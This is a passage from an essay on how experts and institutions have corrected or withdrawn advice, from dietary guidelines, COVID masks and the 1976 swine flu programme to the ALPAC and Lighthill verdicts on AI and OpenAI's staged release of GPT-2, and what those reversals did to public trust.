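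The AAP was the quickest to withdraw its advice, seven years before LEAP's results came out. It did so after looking again at whether there was good evidence for the advice, without waiting for proof that it was wrong. The heart association and the federal departments kept the cholesterol limit long after large studies had failed to support it. According to McNamara, some researchers hesitated to challenge a consensus, and others distrusted any study the egg industry had paid for.

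All three pieces of advice relied on indirect measures of harm, such as blood cholesterol instead of heart attacks and eczema instead of peanut allergy. Researchers use these measures because the real outcome takes years to appear. The LEAP trial enrolled its first infant in December 2006 and published its results in February 2015. Until such trials end, experts depend largely on observational studies, in which people who eat a food differ in many other ways from those who don't.

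Parents and politicians did not want to wait that long. McGovern said senators could not wait for all the evidence. Carroll and a colleague, Ron Keren, write in an editorial quoted by Lin that the committees on allergies faced "a plausible theory, rising anxiety, and pressure to give families an answer". It can be right to act on weak evidence if delay is dangerous and the advice is harmless. But the experts who thought avoiding peanuts was harmless had no better evidence for its safety than for its benefit. They could have said they did not know, as the AAP did in 2008.

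Carroll and Keren want panels to grade their evidence, reassess their advice at fixed intervals, and get trials funded before they issue guidance. Grading would have helped with the advice to avoid peanuts until age three, since parents would have seen that the age was a guess. Fixed intervals are less of a safeguard, because the government revises its dietary guidelines every five years and still kept the cholesterol limit in 2000, 2005 and 2010.

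Advice also lasts longer once it becomes part of a rule. American food labels still show cholesterol as a percentage of 300 milligrams, more than a decade after the guidelines dropped that limit. For years, schools in the federal lunch programme could serve only low-fat or fat-free milk. This is a weaker example, because the limit on saturated fat that the milk rule was based on is still in force, though supporters of whole milk cite it as a rule that outlasted its evidence.

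### The 2026 guidelines

On 7 January 2026, the two federal departments published new guidelines with the slogan "eat real food". The National Law Review describes a ten-page guide with an upside-down pyramid that has protein, full-fat dairy, vegetables, fruit and healthy fats at the top and whole grains at the bottom. The guidelines are stricter about added sugar and highly processed food, and they recommend full-fat dairy over low-fat. Food Processing's *Dietary Guidelines Encourage Animal Proteins, 'Healthy' Fats* (2026) lists butter and beef tallow with olive oil among the recommended cooking fats.

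But the departments kept the limit on saturated fat at 10% of calories, or about 22 grams for someone who eats 2,000 calories a day. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21 grams, which leaves almost nothing for meat, cheese or eggs. The article *I served on the expert committee that advised the government* reports a similar result from planning a day's menu. Anyone who saw only the pyramid could easily and wrongly conclude that the government no longer considered saturated fat a cause of heart disease.

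The dispute over politics is mainly about procedure. The STOP Obesity Alliance's *The New Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025-2030* (2026) explains that an independent committee normally supplies the scientific basis for the guidelines. This time the departments set its report aside and published a separate document on the science. The consumer group CSPI objects that the committee had told Americans to favour plant protein, whereas the new guidelines emphasise meat, butter and full-fat dairy. The departments also departed from the committee's advice in 2020, when they rejected its call to lower the limits on added sugar and alcohol.

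Some of the guidelines' advice has support. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* describes progress on added sugar but contradictions on saturated fat. Associations of heart specialists praised the emphasis on vegetables, fruit and whole grains but warned against high-fat dairy, according to Patient Care Online's *Updated Dietary Guidelines Emphasize Protein, Full-Fat Dairy, and Limits on Ultra-Processed Foods* (2026). Scientists disagree about whole milk, and some recent studies have found no harm from it.

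Evidence could therefore explain part of the change on dairy, but it doesn't explain the guidelines as a whole well. If the departments had become convinced that saturated fat is safe, they would have raised the limit. The New Pine Plains Herald notes that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had already blamed seed oils for chronic disease, a view that medical research does not support. The newspaper also reports that a law signed the same month lets schools serve full-fat milk again. Under that law, schools do not count milk fat when they check whether their meals are within the saturated fat limit.

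## Corrected claims in pandemic advice and climate reports, and what they did to trust

A body that publicly corrects itself may lose some of the trust that made people follow its advice, so it has a reason to delay. How much trust it deserves to lose depends on whether it is fixing an error, updating on new evidence or withdrawing a claim it could never support. The dietary reversals took years, while those on masks, airborne spread, Himalayan glaciers and swine flu took between a month and three years, and people argued about them in public as they happened.

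### Masks for the public

Around the start of March 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, tweeted "STOP BUYING MASKS!" He said both that masks would not protect the public from COVID-19 and that health workers needed them. Many governments gave similar advice. Laestadius, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online National Health Agency Mask Guidance for the Public*, checked the health agency websites of 25 countries and regions with many cases that month. Sixteen told the general public not to wear masks. Austria was the only one outside Asia and the Middle East to recommend them.

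The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed its advice on 3 April and recommended cloth masks in public. According to *Narratives, masks and COVID-19*, it cited new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. The WHO followed on 5 June.

*Public Health and Risk Communication During COVID-19* lists the main reasons for the original advice: there was little evidence that masks worked, hospitals were short of them, and officials feared that people would wear them badly or feel too safe. The shortage justified asking people to leave masks for nurses, and the thin evidence justified saying that nobody knew how well masks worked, but neither justified saying that masks don't work. The tweet also didn't explain why nurses would need masks if masks gave no protection. Nurses work close to the sick and learn to fit their masks properly.

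The recommendation therefore changed largely because officials had learned that people without symptoms could be infectious, which meant that a mask could protect others from a wearer who felt well. But the flat statement that masks were ineffective was unsupported, although it may not have been very far from the truth. A large randomised trial in Bangladeshi villages later found that handing out and promoting surgical masks cut symptomatic infections by about 11%. Comparisons between countries suggest a much bigger effect but are less reliable. *Association of Country-wide Coronavirus Mortality with Demographics, Testing, Lockdowns* reported that 24 countries and territories that favoured masks early averaged only 1.5 deaths per million people by 9 May 2020. These included Taiwan and South Korea, which also took many other measures against the virus.

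### "COVID19 is NOT airborne"

At a press conference on 11 February 2020, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the new coronavirus was airborne. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* recounts that minutes later he apologised for using "the military word" and said that "airborne" meant spread by droplets. On 28 March the WHO tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" and labelled the opposite view misinformation.

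The dispute was about the size of the particles that carry the virus. Large droplets fall to the ground within a metre or two, so people can protect themselves by keeping their distance and washing their hands. Aerosols are smaller and can hang in the air for hours, which makes ventilation and well-fitting masks more important. The WHO had reason to think that people mostly caught the virus at close range, but that does not rule out aerosols, which are also most concentrated near the person breathing them out.

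In *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) trace the mistake to 1910, when the American health official Charles Chapin persuaded the profession that diseases hardly ever spread through the air. Chapin was reacting against the much older belief that bad air caused most disease. For the next five decades, specialists regarded airborne spread as negligible or minor for every major respiratory disease, until an experiment in 1962 showed that tuberculosis spreads that way. In 2020 they still tended to assume droplet transmission and to demand proof only of aerosol transmission. Several of these researchers had publicly pressed the WHO to change its position, so they are not neutral, but the WHO's own statements support their account of how slowly it did so.

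*Changing views of how COVID spreads* quotes those statements in order. In July 2020 the WHO wrote that aerosol spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out". In October it accepted that this can happen, and in April 2021 it accepted that aerosols can travel further than a metre. It first called the virus "airborne" on 23 December 2021. Jimenez and colleagues add that the WHO had begun to promote ventilation in November 2020 without explaining why, and that neither it nor the CDC publicised its change of position in press conferences or major campaigns. The WHO left the tweet up, telling The BMJ that its policy is not to delete anything it has published.

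The tweet's claim was unsupported. It was already true in March that aerosol transmission "cannot be ruled out", so the later statements were more than ordinary updates, although evidence for aerosols did accumulate during 2020. According to The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error*, Soumya Swaminathan said when leaving her post as WHO chief scientist that the WHO should have acknowledged aerosols much earlier "based on the available evidence", and that the delay had harmed the organisation.

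Part of the trouble was vocabulary, because infection specialists had reserved "airborne" for a few diseases, such as measles, that clearly spread between rooms. In the WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024), an international group later proposed common terms for all pathogens that travel "through the air". But the advice was also wrong in substance. People spent time and money disinfecting surfaces and putting up plastic screens, measures that do little against aerosols.

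### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In 2007, the IPCC wrote that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others and that, if this continued, the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 was "very high" (Raloff, *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*). The glaciologist Graham Cogley traced the date to a *New Scientist* report about an unpublished study. He also found an article estimating that glaciers could shrink to a fifth of their area by 2350. Somebody may have misread 2350 as 2035, although an IPCC scientist denied that this article was a source (MIT Technology Review, *Climate change authority admits mistake*, 2010). The Associated Press counted five errors in the IPCC's paragraph (*UN climate report riddled with errors on glaciers*, 2010).

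The IPCC (2010) admitted that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and that it had not applied its own standards of evidence. The claim had appeared in a 938-page volume and its technical summary, but not in the short summary that governments approve line by line. The IPCC stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers would shrink faster during the century and leave less water for people downstream.

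The InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, investigated the IPCC's procedures and found in August 2010 that some reviewers had commented on the glacier passage and that the authors had not dealt with their comments adequately. This differed from an earlier report in MIT Technology Review that nobody had challenged the date during the IPCC's review. The council recommended more power for review editors to insist that authors answer reviewers' comments, stricter checks on sources that had not been peer reviewed, and a policy on conflicts of interest. It also criticised the working group responsible for the passage for expressing high confidence in statements that had little evidence behind them.

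Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a plain error. Glaciologists already knew enough to reject the date, and anyone who checked the citation could have caught it, so the IPCC could correct it without any new discovery.

It is hard to say how much the mistake reduced trust, because it became news about two months after someone published emails stolen from British climate researchers, and surveys cannot separate the effects of the two. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the emails reduced Americans' trust in climate scientists, but mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views.

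### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, a recruit at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, died of influenza. The CDC found that several men there had caught a swine virus related to the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Thirteen fell ill, and blood tests suggested that several hundred more had been infected. No spread between people was found anywhere else in the world.

The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, according to *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study by Neustadt and Fineberg commissioned by the next health secretary, Joseph Califano. None of the advisers gave a figure at the meeting. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memorandum that called a pandemic "a strong possibility" and proposed vaccinating the whole population. President Gerald Ford announced the programme that month.

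Vaccination started on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The pandemic never came, but doctors began to see Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and occasionally kill, in people who had just been vaccinated. On 16 December the government suspended the programme. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* reports an estimated excess of about ten cases per million vaccinations, which would be at least 400 cases. Califano dismissed Sencer the following February.

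The suspension was an update, because a side effect this rare shows up only after millions of people have been vaccinated. The CDC found it through an unusually thorough system set up to look for side effects. Nobody could rule out a pandemic, but the warning was partly an overclaim, since "strong possibility" poorly describes a 2% to 20% chance. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, write that the CDC had deliberately played down the comparison with 1918. Yet the memorandum's list of facts, quoted by Neustadt and Fineberg, links the virus to the 1918 pandemic, which it says killed 450,000 Americans.

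Refusing to give a number also made it harder for the government to change course. In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg point out that Ford had heard only that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. This was as true in August as in March, so a summer without swine flu gave him no grounds to reconsider. If somebody had said 10% in March, Ford could have asked in August whether it was still 10%.

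Neustadt and Fineberg thought the programme had hardly affected the general public's trust, though they admitted that nobody had good data. But doctors, journalists and politicians came to treat it as a standard example of failure, and a television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had "lost its innocence". Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, but argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake.

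### Experiments on reversals and uncertainty

None of these cases shows what would have happened to trust without the reversal. Surveys and experiments can get closer to an answer, though most measure what people think of the speaker rather than what they then do.

Rebekah Nagler (2014) surveyed 631 American adults about contradictory nutrition news, such as reports that wine or coffee is good for you and later reports that it is bad. People who had come across more of it were more confused about what to eat and more likely to agree that nutrition scientists keep changing their minds. Both the confusion and that belief were associated with more doubt about advice that hardly anybody disputes, such as exercising and eating fruit and vegetables. If contradictory news causes this doubt, a reversal on eggs could weaken a campaign about vegetables. The survey cannot establish that the news is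 the cause, because people who already distrust nutrition science may be quicker to notice or remember its contradictions.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) ran five experiments on how more than 6,000 Americans responded to scientific models of COVID-19. When the researchers played down the uncertainty in a projection, support for policies based on it could rise in the short term. When they told people that the projection had since changed, that gain could shrink, and trust in science could fall below where it would otherwise have been. In some versions, emphasising the uncertainty at the outset also reduced trust. An official who thinks only about the short term may therefore do best to sound certain, which may leave others to deal with any later revision.

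The way a source expresses uncertainty seems to affect how much people trust it. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this with 5,780 people in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, either on its own, with a numerical range around it, or with a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Both additions made people see the figure as less certain. The range hardly affected their trust in the figure or its source, while the sentence lowered it slightly. Unlike a range, the sentence doesn't show readers how wrong the figure might be, and some may take its vagueness as a sign that the source is hiding something or is incompetent.

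The public health doctors of 1976 believed the opposite. Neustadt and Fineberg report that they thought numbers would encourage public misunderstanding and considered it unprofessional to give any that did not come from a laboratory. The experiments suggest that they could have given a range without losing much trust. But van der Bles and colleagues used statistics such as unemployment, where the range comes from a standard calculation. A range of 2% to 20% for a pandemic would have come from a dozen people's hunches, and readers might have trusted it less. The participants also did not later learn that a figure had been wrong. In a small British trial by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022), participants did get bad news about a vaccine, and it did more damage among those who had first read a confident announcement than among those whose announcement had admitted uncertainty.

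Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) had more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read descriptions of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine, some open about its drawbacks and others vague and reassuring. Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories. An open agency might therefore have to accept fewer vaccinations this year in the hope that people will listen next time. The experiment did not follow people long enough to see whether they do, and it measured only what they said they would do about a hypothetical vaccine.

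Researchers also looked for effects of the actual reversals in mask advice. *Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic* examined Twitter posts from before and after the CDC recommended masks in 2020 and relaxed that advice in 2021. The share of mask-related tweets expressing trust was lower after both changes. However, people who tweet about masks are not typical of the public, and different people may be tweeting from one week to the next. *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities*, a study of comments on the CDC's Facebook page, found that distrust after the 2020 reversal tended to follow users' existing views.

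### Trust in scientists since the pandemic began

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked since 2016 how much confidence people have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the latest survey, from October 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the corresponding figures for medical scientists. The table shows the percentage of American adults with at least a fair amount of confidence.

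| | April 2020 | November 2020 | December 2021 | October 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, all adults | 87 | 84 | 77 | 73 | 77 |
| Scientists, Republicans | 85 | 77 | 63 | 61 | 65 |
| Medical scientists, all adults | 89 | 85 | 78 | 78 | 79 |

Confidence in scientists fell by 14 points between April 2020 and October 2023 and has since recovered by four. The timing suggests that the first reversal on masks did not cause most of the fall. Both the CDC and the WHO had changed their advice by June 2020, but confidence had fallen only three points by that November. The steepest fall came in the following year, during arguments over vaccines, school closures and vaccine mandates. The CDC also changed its mask advice twice more in 2021, which could have contributed. It told vaccinated people that they could stop wearing masks indoors, then asked them to start again when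 the Delta variant spread.

Democrats heard the same reversals as Republicans, yet their confidence barely changed and stood at 90% in October 2025. The reversals therefore cannot have had the same effect on everyone. They may have given people who already distrusted the authorities a reason to distrust them more, as the Facebook study suggests.

April 2020 is also an unusually high starting point, because people tend to rally round experts at the start of a crisis. The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in medical scientists was 84% in 2016 and 79% in 2025. The share with a great deal of confidence rose from 24% in 2016 to 35% in January 2019 and 43% in April 2020, then fell to 29% by 2025, still above its 2016 level. More people had little or no confidence in 2025 than in 2016 or 2019.

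*The surprising truth about trust in science* cites research that describes Americans' declining trust in scientists as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. Scientists still rank well above business leaders and elected officials in Pew's surveys.

More recently, trust in federal health agencies has fallen. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, about three-quarters of Americans had confidence in the CDC and two other health agencies in 2024, compared with about 61% in February 2026. The February survey also found more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in their leaders (SSRS, *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders*). *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that people's confidence in their own doctors and other healthcare providers stayed high in surveys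 up to August. This looks more like a reaction to who runs the agencies than a general loss of faith in medicine.

### What false alarms do to behaviour

American tornado warnings provide the best field evidence on behaviour, because forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm rates. After they allowed for other differences, such as tornado strength, a rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is probably because people who have sheltered for nothing several times are slower to shelter again.

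Survey results are less consistent. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their local tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes contributed to the belief that warnings were inaccurate. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether respondents there took protective action. Most respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

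Simmons and Sutter's evidence is stronger on the main question, since deaths are a better measure of behaviour than answers to a questionnaire. But it compares places that may differ in ways the researchers did not measure. Tornado warnings are also an imperfect guide to larger alarms. A family may hear several in one spring and lose half an hour each time, whereas a false alarm about a pandemic may come once in a generation and cause far greater losses.

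### Deciding when to warn

A simple calculation shows how the harm from a false alarm should affect the decision to warn. Let *p* be the probability that a disaster is coming. A warning makes people take precautions that cost *C* and prevent a loss of *L*. If the disaster does not come, the warning also damages the speaker's reputation by *R*.

Issuing a warning always costs *C*, and it costs a further *R* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is *C* + (1 − *p*)*R*. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pL*. The warning is worth issuing when it costs less than silence, which means that

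*p* > (*C* + *R*) / (*L* + *R*)

Suppose precautions cost 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 if disaster struck. If false alarms don't harm the speaker's reputation, the speaker should warn whenever the probability of disaster is above 10/100, or 10%. If a false alarm does reputational damage equal to 20, the threshold rises to 30/120, or 25%. A speaker who sees a 15% chance of disaster should warn in the first case but not in the second.

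This seems to justify caution, but a missed warning costs trust too. The WHO has met both complaints, over the influenza declaration of 2009 and its slow start in 2020. If a missed warning costs *M* in reputation, silence has an expected cost of *p*(*L* + *M*), and the bar becomes

*p* > (*C* + *R*) / (*L* + *R* + *M*)

With *M* also at 20, the bar falls from 0.25 to 30/140, or about 0.21. To bring it back to 0.10, *M* would have to be 180, nine times as large as *R*, because at that probability a warning turns out to be false nine times as often as silence turns out to be a mistake. When disasters are unlikely, false alarms do more damage overall than missed warnings, unless people resent a missed warning far more than a false alarm.

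In 1976, a federal health official who talked to Sencer imagined what people would say if a pandemic struck while the vaccine sat unused: "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator". CDC staff also feared that the public would accuse them of crying wolf if no pandemic came. Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign that Sencer or anyone above him had considered how a false alarm would affect the agency's credibility, even though it was always more likely that no pandemic would come.

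*R* and *M* should include only losses to the public. If people ignore the next warning and die, as the tornado study suggests, those deaths belong in the calculation. Officials will be tempted to count a lost job or an embarrassing week as well, but they should leave those out.

These costs can change what advisers should recommend. The advisers' private estimates ranged from 2% to 20%. With the invented figures above and no reputational cost, those near the top of that range should have favoured vaccinating everyone and those near the bottom should have opposed it. With *R* at 20, and *M* at either 0 or 20, all of them should have opposed it.

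But they did not have to decide everything at once. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, wanted to know what evidence would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. Making vaccine is far cheaper than injecting a whole country with it, and endangers nobody's health. If a stockpile cost 2, did no harm to reputation and still let the government prevent the full loss of 100, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.02. The government could then have started injections after, say, a second outbreak of a size announced in advance, when the probability would have been much higher.

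Sencer's staff had already considered a stockpile and rejected it because the vaccine took two weeks to work, influenza spreads through a city in less time than that, and air travellers would carry it across the country. Some loss would have been unavoidable by the time injections began. But even if a stockpile could prevent only half of the loss, the bar would rise only to 2/50, or 0.04. A stockpile would be a bad bet only if the states could not have vaccinated people fast enough to prevent even half. Some of the officials most sceptical of the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of a second outbreak.

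How much a false alarm damages a speaker's reputation also depends on what the speaker said. If nothing happens, a forecaster who called disaster "a strong possibility" will look wrong to most people, but one who gave it a 15% chance has not been proved wrong. Stating the odds may persuade fewer people to take precautions now, as openness about drawbacks did in the vaccine experiment. But it also makes a false alarm less damaging, so a warning is worth giving at a lower probability.

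## Official verdicts on AI before 2020

Before 2020, the official statements about AI that had the most effect on funding were about what machines could not do. The ALPAC report on machine translation in 1966 and James Lighthill's survey of AI in 1973 gave the American and British governments grounds to stop funding research. Mistakenly pessimistic verdicts are harder to expose than false alarms. Everyone can see when a predicted pandemic fails to arrive, but if a funder drops a line of research because it looks hopeless, nobody may find out whether it would have worked.

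### Machine translation, 1966

In the 1950s, American agencies that wanted to read Soviet science began paying for research on translating Russian by computer. In 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), also acting for the Department of Defense and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), two members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

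The committee's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), asked whether computers could give the government better, faster or cheaper translations than the ones it already bought from people. It imagined an agency that needed 11 million words of Russian translated each year, and made rough estimates of the cost:

| Method | Quality | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | Good | $440,000 |
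| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| The government's pool of freelance translators | Fair | $240,000 |
| Computer output corrected by people | Fair | $400,000 |
| Raw computer output | Unsatisfactory | Over $80,000 |
| Translators using computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

Corrected machine translations cost much more than freelance translations of similar quality. Uncorrected ones were cheap but hard to read. In a test with physics texts, their readers were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. One system translated a phrase meaning "cells of various tissues" as "cages of different fabrics".

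The committee also calculated when raw output would be worth using despite its faults. Raw output saved $13.97 per 1,000 Russian words compared with the freelance pool, but the extra reading time cost about 80 cents per reader, so the saving disappeared with the 18th reader. One agency made 175 copies of most of its translations, and the committee counted each copy as a reader, although it warned elsewhere against translations that nobody reads. It also assumed that raw output took twice as long to read. At the speed measured in the physics test, the break-even point would have been between 65 and 85 readers. The economic case against raw output was therefore weaker than it looked, though the case based on quality was still strong.

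ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It recommended funding both computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) and practical improvements to translation, such as better glossaries. A letter at the front of the report proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. This was more per year than the government had been spending on machine translation and related work, which the committee put at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks research on machine translation in the United States had received only $12 to $13 million of that $20 million.

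Government research administrators attacked the ALPAC report within weeks. *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation* (Titus, 1967) relays their complaint that the committee had judged the Air Force's translation system on material from 1964 or earlier, although the system had improved since. They also disputed the committee's claim that translators were in surplus. The committee had counted 523 people on a Washington employment office's list, some of whom were visitors to the country or had never taken a test in technical translation. Hutchins adds that the committee unfairly compared general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, with a 1954 demonstration built to handle a small set of chosen sentences.

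Titus also thought it premature to abandon machine translation after twelve years. Winfred Lehmann, who ran a research centre at the University of Texas, said that doctors would not shelve a new heart pump because it failed at first. This criticism is only partly fair, because ALPAC wanted more long-term research on language, though it did not want the government to fund that research in the hope of better translation.

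The report gets too much credit for the cuts that followed. Fineberg's first check is whether a change was already under way, and these cuts were. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that agencies had been losing faith in machine translation, and reducing its funding, for four or five years. Georgetown University, a pioneer in the field, had received nothing since 1963. After the report, the NSF office that had supported machine translation stopped supporting it directly, while the Air Force, the largest backer, at first changed little. A project at Texas continued until 1975.

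ALPAC probably did more to prolong the shortage of funding for machine translation than to start it. Hutchins writes that an interest in the field became "almost shameful", and that substantial American funding did not return for about twenty years. According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the NSF gave the subject no further attention until 1985.

The committee's forecast was good. It admitted that nobody could rule out machine translation arriving quickly, but thought this very unlikely. Georgetown's project director, Ross Macdonald, told *Science* that freely usable machine translation would arrive within five years, a prediction that was wrong by decades. Phones now translate between dozens of languages for free, largely because researchers learned to train computers on huge collections of translated text. This does not refute the committee's 1966 claim about the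 "immediate prospect", but many readers had taken that claim to mean that machine translation would never work.

Two of the committee's other claims were doubtful even in 1966. It had said that no *useful* machine translation of scientific text existed, but between 16 and 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had regularly used raw computer translations for two years. They valued the speed, although they disliked the grammar. The committee also found no pressing need for machine translation, but it had looked only at what American agencies wanted from Russian documents. It did not consider businesses, other languages, or how much more people might translate if translation cost almost nothing.

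### Lighthill's survey, 1973

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research when its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluid flow, had no background in AI and spent about two months on the survey. The council published it with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

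Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. B, for "building robots", was supposed to bridge the two, and included programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks. Lighthill saw respectable though disappointing progress in A and C, and predicted that they would separate and join neighbouring fields. He thought B had failed, and that its failure undermined the case for treating AI as a single subject.

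Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *n* options at each step and looks *r* steps ahead, it has to consider *n*ʳ sequences. With 30 options per move, roughly the number in a chess position, looking six moves ahead means checking 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Looking eight moves ahead takes 900 times as much work, so a computer 900 times as fast can look only two moves further in the same time. Programs avoided the explosion by using heuristics, rules of thumb that tell them where to search. But people had to supply these rules for each problem, so Lighthill saw the intelligence as mostly human. He concluded that it was unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the 20th century.

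Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that finding good heuristics was one of the purposes of the work Lighthill wanted to drop. He said the B in category B should stand for *basic* research, because it studied how any intelligent system could work and had produced programming languages that the other two categories relied on. Nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. His objection was sound even in 1973, because the explosion rules out exhaustive search but doesn't show that every method of narrowing the search will fail.

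Donald Michie, who led the robotics work at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had listed leading American researchers among his sources but had read their papers without asking their views. One of those researchers, John McCarthy of Stanford, noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in June 1973, and the BBC televised the debate.

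But not all researchers in AI and related fields opposed Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with his conclusions and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a varied set of activities. Even Sutherland thought much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories.

Lighthill also relied on ALPAC. He described machine translation as the field's most notorious disappointment and said that nothing since 1966 had cast doubt on the academy's verdict. This was weak confirmation, because the verdict had discouraged research that might have contradicted it.

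Lighthill did not recommend specific cuts, but a historical overview published with the online edition blames his survey for a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the research council, lasting almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale, and Britain's next attempt at a major programme grew out of a meeting in September 1982.

The council may already have wanted this answer. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), a study based on Lighthill's papers, found that the council had given the supposedly independent author a "preliminary steer". The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs at a time when Edinburgh was pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. Lighthill's later account suggests that the survey also helped to settle a local quarrel. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, he wrote that it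 had allowed Edinburgh to reorganise its AI work "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

However, the steer does not mean that Lighthill wrote what he was told. Agar also shows that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, which would have counted against category B anyway. The council also had contrary advice from a panel of its own computing committee, which had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Most likely, the council chose someone whose outlook suited its doubts, then used his reputation to justify cautious spending. If so, British AI might have been poorly funded for a decade even without Lighthill, but the council would have found this harder to defend.

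Some of Lighthill's judgements looked mistaken before 2000, the end of the period his forecasts covered. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but banks were using it on cheques in the 1990s. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, though it used roughly the method Lighthill had described, combining fast search with an evaluation of positions that relied on human expertise. He was right in his larger forecast that nobody would build a general learning system with broad knowledge before 2000. That was closer to the truth than the prediction of some AI researchers, who had written to him that machines would be more intelligent than people by then.

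Lighthill explicitly refused to speculate beyond the end of the twentieth century, so it would be wrong to count today's general-purpose models against his forecast. He was less cautious in concluding that AI had no future as a single field. He assumed that programs would always need people to supply detailed knowledge of each problem, but systems that learn from large amounts of data have since removed much of that need.

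### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI released a small version with about 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. The decision resembled a precautionary designation, except that OpenAI had not defined a threshold beforehand. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

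OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May 2019, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the August version 6.72, so releasing the full model added little to the risk that people would believe generated text.

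Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, said it was hyping the model and spreading fear while making its results harder to reproduce. Journalists had been able to try the full model before most scientists could. In August, despite the restriction, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they said had taken about $50,000 worth of computing.

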